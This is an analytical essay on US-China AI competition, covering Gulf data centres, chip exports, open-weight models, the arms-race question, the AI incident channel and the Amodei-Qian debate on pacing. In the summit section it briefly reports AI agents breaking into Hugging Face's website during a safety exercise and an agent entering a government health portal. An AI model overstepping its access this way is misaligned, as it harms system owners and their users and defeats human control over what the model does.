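A war that began in February 2026 made building in the Gulf riskier. The United States and Israel launched airstrikes on Iran, which then fired missiles and drones at neighbours that host American forces. In March the attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September. In April the Iranian military released a video that named Stargate UAE as a possible target and showed its location on a map. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, where American troops are stationed.

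Six people familiar with the matter told Reuters that the UAE was revising its plan for an AI data centre campus after Iranian attacks (The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*). Several said the single campus would probably become a network of sites across the country. Officials were considering air defences, blast-resistant concrete and underground buildings, and might put the most sensitive facilities inside mountains. G42 replied that work on the campus was progressing as planned.

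Both accounts could be true, because the sources expected the first phase to continue with some extra protection. Khazna's executive also said its existing data centres kept running throughout the conflict. He was trying to reassure customers, but the two enclosed buildings are reasonable evidence that construction didn't stop.

The later phases are more doubtful. Spreading them out means every site needs its own grid connection, backup power and cooling. It also makes the sites less suitable for training large models, which works best when the chips are close together. Running finished models suffers less, since each site can process requests on its own. In October a former commander of Iran's Revolutionary Guards warned that AI facilities across the region could become targets if the fighting resumed.

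### Could the chips help China?

American critics of the Gulf deals worry most that China will benefit. The New Arab's *Microsoft unveils $15.2 billion AI investments in UAE* reports Washington's concern that advanced chips could reach rivals despite export controls. G42's past links to Chinese companies make this concern reasonable.

Supporters answer that a modern AI server is hard to smuggle. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, argued that racks of these chips weigh about two tons and that an inspector could visit a data centre and count them. This is a good reply to the fear that chips will leave the UAE, but it doesn't address Chinese customers using the chips over the internet, as many already do in Southeast Asia. The agreement therefore depends on checking who the customers are, and the two governments have promised to tighten those checks. The licences for G42 and Humain also require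 regular reports.

Another objection is that the United States is putting valuable computing power where it can't fully protect it, a concern made much stronger by the attacks of March 2026. A host government could also make demands once American companies depend on its power stations. Supporters can reply that Washington would keep considerable influence, because American companies will operate most of the capacity and the UAE still needs new chips every few years.

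### Saudi Arabia, South Korea and India

Humain, owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, announced plans as large as the UAE's but has made less progress so far. Particle.news' *U.S. Clears Nvidia AI Chip Exports to Saudi Humain and UAE's G42* summarises plans for about 600,000 Nvidia chips, a 500 MW data centre for Elon Musk's company xAI, and AMD chips needing up to 1 GW by 2030. The November 2025 export licence covers about 6% of the Nvidia chips.

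South Korea bargains from a different position because the American industry also depends on it. Samsung and SK Hynix make most of the high-bandwidth memory that Nvidia's chips need. The diffusion rule would not have limited chip exports to South Korea. In October 2025 Nvidia announced that it would supply the Korean government and Korean companies, including Samsung, SK, Hyundai and Naver, with more than 260,000 chips, about eight times the number covered by G42's licence.

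South Korea is also under American pressure, even though its companies are valuable to Washington. Samsung and SK Hynix have large memory factories in China that need American equipment. In August 2025 BIS said it would end the standing permission that let them bring in that equipment. It later replaced the permission with annual approvals, which the companies need to maintain their factories.

India offers a huge market and many engineers. American companies have mostly funded their own projects there. In October 2025 Google promised to spend $15 billion over five years on a data-centre hub in the south-eastern city of Visakhapatnam, and in December Microsoft promised to invest $17.5 billion in India. India has kept some distance from both superpowers. It has banned many Chinese apps since 2020, yet its technology minister said in January 2025 that Indian servers would host DeepSeek's open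 models.

### The Chinese offer

A country can use a Chinese open-weight model without permission from Beijing or Washington, and can run it on American chips. Researchers from MIT and Hugging Face, the main site for sharing such models, found that Chinese models made up about 17% of downloads in the year to August 2025, compared with just under 16% for American ones. Downloads measure developers' interest better than daily use, because one company may download a model many times while another may download it once and serve millions of people.

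Usage figures show a smaller and less even Chinese presence. OpenRouter, a service that sends developers' requests to many different models, reported that Chinese open models handled about 13% of its traffic on average in the year to November 2025, and nearly 30% in some weeks. Microsoft estimated in January 2026 that DeepSeek had 56% of the chatbot market in Belarus, 49% in Cuba and 43% in Russia. It also estimated that Africans used DeepSeek two to four times as much as people in other regions. These figures suggest that Lee was partly right about Africa, although Microsoft competes with DeepSeek and all the figures predate most of the models of 2026.

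Even close American partners use Chinese models. In September 2025 researchers at the UAE's AI university and G42 released K2 Think, a reasoning model built on Alibaba's Qwen. Singapore's national AI programme adopted Qwen two months later for a model of Southeast Asian languages. Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, said in early 2025 that it was running DeepSeek in one of its data centres.

Huawei's chips have found a much smaller market abroad. An American official told Congress in June 2025 that the company could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year and would probably deliver most or all of them within China. In May 2025, a Malaysian deputy minister announced that her country would install 3,000 Huawei chips, but her ministry withdrew the statement the next day.

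American pressure was part of the reason. On the day it dropped the diffusion rule, BIS announced that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world would violate American export controls. It soon softened this to a warning about "the risks of using" them. A buyer who depends on American chips has good reason to avoid that risk even if Huawei can supply the chips.

### The export programme and Pax Silica

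The Trump administration wanted to replace the diffusion rule's limits with sales. In July 2025 the president ordered the Commerce Department to set up an American AI exports programme. Groups of companies propose complete packages of chips, data centres, models, security and applications, and the government supports the packages it chooses with finance and diplomacy. The programme is meant to make it difficult for a country that buys a complete package to switch to Chinese suppliers later. Open-weight models weaken that plan, because a customer can run a Chinese model such as Qwen on the American hardware.

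In December 2025 the State Department launched Pax Silica, a group of countries that promise to cooperate on AI supply chains, from minerals and energy to chips and computing. Its early members included Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain, Israel and Australia. Qatar and the UAE joined in January 2026 and India in February. The group's declaration isn't legally binding, and membership doesn't guarantee access to chips. In November 2026 BIS imposed new licence requirements on five countries, including Singapore, despite its membership.

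Pax Silica looks like one of Chandler's rival blocs, but its membership doesn't fit Lee's division of the world. Lee expected American companies to win the rich Western markets, and Pax Silica includes Gulf states, India and Singapore, which are outside that group. Several members also trade heavily with China, and the declaration doesn't stop their companies from using Chinese models.

### Alignment, hedging and leverage

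The UAE has aligned itself with the United States on chips and data centres. Reuters reports that it agreed to cut its AI ties with China in return for American technology, and G42 had already removed its Huawei equipment. "We are not hedging," Al Otaiba said in May 2026. That is mostly true of hardware but less true of models, since K2 Think uses a free Chinese model. However, using such a model gives Beijing far less influence than buying Chinese chips would.

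The UAE has also gained some leverage, though less than the plans for 5 GW suggest. It got its agreement by offering money and electricity that most countries in the diffusion rule's middle group could not have matched. But it waited six months for G42's licence and another six for the first chips, and American companies are to receive most of the later ones. Washington can still stop later deliveries by refusing a licence, and by then the UAE will have spent money on a data centre that it can't easily recover.

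South Korea has stronger leverage because nobody can quickly replace its memory factories. India and Saudi Arabia have hedged more than the UAE, combining American investment with Chinese models. Lee was right that the two superpowers would pressure all other countries to choose sides, but he underestimated how much some of them could ask for in return.

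## Trade, talks and the argument over slowing down

Five signs would distinguish an arms race between the United States and China from ordinary business competition: governments running the leading AI projects, official secrecy, safety work cut short because of the foreign rival, a refusal to sell the rival what it most needs, and no negotiated limits. By early December 2026, few of them were visible in the development of frontier models. There is better evidence of an arms race between the two countries' armed forces.

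### Who builds the models

Private companies build the leading models in both countries, and the American government is mostly a customer. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, or $800 million in total. The Manhattan Project's share of GDP in 1944 would be about $120 billion a year in today's economy, 150 times the combined maximum of those contracts.

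The Chinese government directs its companies more closely than the US government does. It has discouraged them from buying Nvidia's chips and requires them to register a chatbot with regulators before offering it to the public. But DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai still choose their own research and compete for users.

The talks between the two governments also show how little control they have over their AI companies. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy at a Washington consultancy, says a planned warning system for AI accidents would first require both governments to make their big AI companies report serious incidents. A government that ran the leading project wouldn't need such a rule.

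### Open weights

In the older stories, such as *2034*, China hides its best technology. Chinese companies have instead let anyone download most of their leading models and have published many of their methods. DeepSeek described in the journal *Nature* how it trained R1.

American companies are more secretive, but mainly to protect their profits and prevent misuse. OpenAI gave competition and safety as its reasons for withholding the details of GPT-4 in March 2023, when its closest competitors were American.

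Both governments have encouraged openness in AI. In July 2026 Xi urged other countries to use open-source AI, and he later proposed an open-source community for the BRICS group of emerging economies, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). The Trump administration's action plan of July 2025 also supports open-weight models. Each government wants other countries to build on its own companies' technology, a reason for giving models away that would not apply to a secret weapon.

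China has shown some signs of growing secrecy. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that officials were advising AI researchers and company founders to avoid travelling to the United States. On 30 November 2026 China announced that exporters of some walking robots would need licences from 29 December. *Trump-Xi-Gipfel in Miami* (2026), an article on a German investors' website, reports that limits on selected AI products will follow. If these limits cover the parameters of language models, the old prediction of secrecy will look much more accurate.

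### Safety and speed

American politicians and companies have often cited foreign competition as a reason for fewer rules. Trump said in September 2026 that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House for relief from state AI laws and pointed to DeepSeek as evidence that the American lead was narrowing. A month earlier, Google had dropped its promise not to develop AI for weapons. Its executives cited a global competition for AI leadership but didn't name China.

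Companies that shortened their safety tests because of a Chinese model are harder to find. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time for some tests from months to days under competitive pressure, but the competitors in question were mainly American. Anthropic, by contrast, kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public even though Chinese companies were only months behind.

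Companies rarely admit to skimping on safety, so the lack of examples is weak evidence that they haven't done it. Still, the precipice model, in which a close rival tempts each team to take risks, seems to fit the race among American companies better than the one between the United States and China.

### Selling chips to a rival

The chip sales are hardest to explain for anyone who thinks this is an arms race. In January 2026 the US government opened the way for Nvidia to sell China the H200 in return for a quarter of the revenue. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent confirmed on 20 November that the H200 was still the best chip China could buy with a licence, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He also said few orders had come in.

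One possible reply is that a sale doesn't prove there is no arms race, because governments in an arms race make mistakes. In 1946 and 1947 Britain sold Rolls-Royce jet engines to the Soviet Union. Soviet engineers copied them for the MiG-15 fighter, which American and British pilots faced over Korea. But the American officials who approved H200 sales can't have overlooked the chip's military uses, because their own department had restricted weaker chips on military grounds in 2022.

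A better reply is that Washington reserves Nvidia's newest chips for the US and friendly countries, and that it restricted the renting of chips abroad three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November. This fits a government that wants to stay ahead and is willing to profit from older chips, but not one that expects a decisive contest soon.

China's reluctance to buy American chips also suggests that it expects a rivalry lasting decades, for which it might accept worse chips now to build up its own industry. If it thought the next two years would settle everything, it would take every chip it could get. Bessent thinks that China's chip industry is "probably many years behind".

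Ordinary trade has meanwhile become easier. In May 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to set up a Board of Trade, which is working on tariff cuts for about $30 billion of goods in each direction. It first met by video on 13 November, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Anews' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026) reports that the board's officials held farm talks in Beijing ten days later. Easier trade is weak evidence for or against an arms race, because the United States also sold grain to the Soviet Union in the 1970s, when both were building missiles.

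The United States and China are cutting military supply links with each other while civilian trade continues. China has extended the suspension of its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States until 27 January 2027. But Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund points out in Alaska Native News' *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) that China still forbids sales to American military users. From 1 January 2027, American arms companies may no longer buy magnets from China.

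### The armed forces and the slogan

People who reject the term "arms race" have most trouble explaining the military evidence. In August 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous drones and similar systems within two years. Officials said it was meant to offset China's greater numbers of ships, missiles and troops. For 2026 the Pentagon asked Congress for $13.4 billion for autonomous systems. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council says in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that China's armed forces want AI to speed up their decisions so that they can act before an enemy does.

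The term "arms race" describes drones and battlefield software fairly well. That doesn't mean chatbots and coding assistants are part of the same race, although armed forces use them too.

The American government doesn't make this distinction. It called its 2025 action plan *Winning the Race*, and critics of the phrase have to explain why the government keeps using it. Their best answer is that the slogan helps companies that want lighter regulation and officials who want bigger budgets. The plan also promotes exports of American AI, which suggests that the government was thinking at least as much about market share as about war. This answer is reasonable for frontier models, but it doesn't explain Replicator.

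### The September summit

The AI talks began as part of the trade talks. Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng met in New York around 20 September 2026 and discussed a way to communicate about AI problems, as eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China as officials set stage* (2026) reported. China's commerce ministry later called the discussion the first dialogue on AI and said it was part of the trade negotiations, according to Wallstreetcn's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026).

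Trump and Xi then met in Washington, and on 25 September the White House announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The Chinese government confirmed both the next day. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two texts, which are almost the same but not quite:

| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
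| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |

"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026), but the Chinese text doesn't use it.

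The two presidents also described the purpose differently. Before the summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too. Xi spoke of managing the technology and keeping it under human control.

Triolo thinks a likely reason to use an incident channel would be that an AI agent, a program that acts on its own, had broken into computers in the other country. VOA mentions that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models had already broken into the website Hugging Face during a safety exercise, and Australia said that an OpenAI agent had entered a government health portal. If something similar shut down a Chinese hospital, the channel could help officials in Beijing find out quickly whether it was an accident or an attack.

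Warnings are difficult because an American official who reports an accident also tells China what American models can do and where the safeguards failed. Triolo says the channel's survival depends on how well the two sides protect such information. They would also need to agree on how serious an incident must be before they report it. By mid-November nobody had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

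Even a working channel would be weak evidence that an arms race was slowing, since Washington and Moscow went on building nuclear weapons for more than two decades after they opened their hotline in 1963.

### Shenzhen and the November deadline

The day after Trump and Xi's next meeting, in Shenzhen, Bessent said on American television that the two had agreed that humans should take part in all major military decisions that involve AI. VOA notes that no written statement from the talks includes the agreement.

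The Chinese accounts are vaguer. In Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi says that the two countries should guard against AI's risks and keep it under human control, but he doesn't mention weapons. The Czech site Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that the Chinese foreign ministry's report doesn't mention them either. It adds that human involvement could mean that a commander approves a whole operation and leaves the individual strikes to a machine, or that the commander has to confirm each strike.

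TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance. On paper, the promise goes further than the one Joe Biden and Xi made in November 2024, which covered only the use of nuclear weapons. But one side has described the new promise on television and the other hasn't repeated it, so it is hard to count as a limit on arms.

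It is also unclear whether the exchange promised for November took place. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that both sides had confirmed it for 27 November (*中美人工智慧對話 登場*), but by early December neither government appeared to have announced that it had been held or postponed. The presidents did discuss AI in Shenzhen, and an official could count that as the exchange. Two days before the scheduled date, the United States announced a planned 20% tariff on Chinese goods, which probably made the meeting harder to hold.

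According to the same newspaper, the two sides had originally agreed only to meet again in the fourth quarter. A December meeting would fit that agreement, but not the November date in both governments' texts. Trump and Xi expect to see each other in Miami on 14 and 15 December.

A quiet or late meeting matters more because the officials don't already know each other well. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue that the two governments need to talk regularly before something goes wrong. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations is less hopeful. VOA reports that he told a panel that September's results may be close to the most the relationship can support, because China is near enough to believe it can catch up.

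### Amodei's limit on slowing down

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. By pacing he means deliberately slowing the development of the most capable models. He thinks that China limits how far democracies can do this. His argument, as Zilan Qian quotes it in an essay for ChinaTalk, needs four premises:

1. Slowing down is worth doing, because it gives people time to make AI safe.
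2. Projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party would not slow down as well.
3. If democracies slowed by more than their lead, those projects would pull ahead.
4. A Chinese lead would be worse than faster development at home.

He concludes that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead, and that they should make the lead "as large as possible".

If the United States leads by eight months and then works at half its normal speed while China continues as before, the lead shrinks by half a month every month and lasts sixteen months. By then the Americans have lost eight months of progress, the same as if they had stopped completely for eight months. Amodei's limit therefore applies to the total delay, however they spread it out.

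The third premise is partly wrong to assume that China's speed doesn't depend on America's. Chinese laboratories learn from American research and train on the answers of American models, so if American companies slowed down, China would slow down somewhat too. The usual estimates of the lead also measure how long China took to match earlier American models, but the room for a pause depends on how long it will take to match the latest ones. One estimate put that at eleven months for Claude Mythos Preview. Both points suggest that democracies have more room to slow down than Amodei's rule seems to allow.

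The second premise is realistic at present, but China isn't the only reason. Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the dialogue to cover ways of testing models before release, which falls far short of an agreement to slow down together. A week later Trump told the leaders in Shenzhen that America opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, The Daily Jagran reports. Nobody knows whether China would accept a joint slowdown if Washington offered one. Amodei calls for global cooperation in the same essay, so his limit is best read as applying until such cooperation exists.

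The fourth premise is a judgment about values and risks. Someone who thinks uncontrolled AI would be equally disastrous whoever built it has less reason to fear a Chinese lead than someone who mainly fears dictatorship.

Amodei also has a commercial interest in the conclusion. That is a reason to look closely at the step from "we can slow down by as much as we lead" to "we must lead by as much as possible", though it doesn't make his argument wrong.

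### Qian's reply

Qian, who studies Chinese AI policy at the research institute GovAI, attacks exactly this step. On a trip to Washington, several people told her that America should get further ahead first, so that it could slow down more comfortably. She asked how far ahead would be far enough, and nobody had a clear answer. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Nobody says how large a lead would be enough to start slowing down.
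2. Chinese models have stayed months behind on every broad measure, yet people keep saying that China is catching up or winning.
3. The measured gap therefore can't be what drives the demand for a bigger lead. People are reacting to other advantages they believe China has: talent, electricity, data, commercial success, popular open-weight models and fast adoption.
4. These advantages are mostly exaggerated, or wouldn't change who leads at the frontier during a slowdown.

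If she is right, no lead will ever feel large enough, and "get ahead first" will remain a permanent argument against regulation.

Her evidence on the fourth premise is uneven. On talent, she cites research that followed 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 of whom were still at American institutions in 2025. She adds that DeepSeek had a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025 and that Chinese laboratories pay about an eighth as much as American ones. This is good evidence that few researchers are returning to China, but it doesn't cover the growing number who never leave, who probably matter more to Chinese laboratories.

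China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States. Qian responds that China has less per person and that its industry uses almost two-thirds of the supply. The per-person figure is irrelevant because a data centre needs spare power nearby, regardless of how much households use. Qian makes a much stronger argument that electricity is useless for AI without advanced chips and memory, and that China is short of both.

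She uses newer figures to argue against Kai-Fu Lee's old premise about data. Only about 1.1% of web content is in Chinese, and apps such as WeChat block outsiders from collecting their text. Raw text also matters less than it did. She cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that post-training took about 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's computing in early 2024 and would take 55% by late 2026. The share for pre-training, which uses most of the raw text, fell from 67% to 7%. Chinese companies still buy much of their specialised post-training data.

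The third premise is the weakest, because it is about motives. People can want a bigger lead without being anxious or misinformed. Estimates of the gap differ by months, tests can miss abilities, and a careful government would want some margin for error. Amodei could also say he has already given a rule under which a country with a seven-month lead can slow down by seven months, starting now.

But this reply concedes a lot to Qian. If a seven-month lead already allows some slowing, those who want to widen the lead before slowing down need to explain why seven months is too little. A useful answer would add the time that safety work needs to the likely error in measuring the gap. If the work takes three months and the measurement could be off by three, a lead of six months is enough, and America probably has that. If the work takes two years, tighter chip controls won't provide the time. Even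 doubling America's computing advantage would add only about three months, at the rate researchers use to convert computing power into time. A two-year delay would need an agreement with China. It isn't obvious in either case that widening the lead should come first.

### What newer scenarios assume

The scenario *AI 2027*, published in 2025 by Kokotajlo, Lifland and others, keeps the two-country race and adds much more detail about China. During 2026, the Chinese laboratories pool their work, sharing first ideas and then model weights and data centres, while 80% of new chips go to one central site. Chinese spies later steal the weights of a leading American model with help from insiders, whom China often coerces through relatives at home. The scenario gives China the equivalent of 3 million H100s by mid-2026, close to ChinaTalk's later estimate of 2.8 million for April 2026. The pooling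 hasn't visibly happened, though, and Qian reports that Chinese companies have little reason to share even their data. The scenario doesn't have the theft happen until early 2027. Anthropic's May 2026 paper on competition in 2028 also describes a contest between two countries, but the company usually attributes China's closeness to distillation and gaps in the chip controls. There is much more public evidence for both of these than for the theft of a frontier model's weights.
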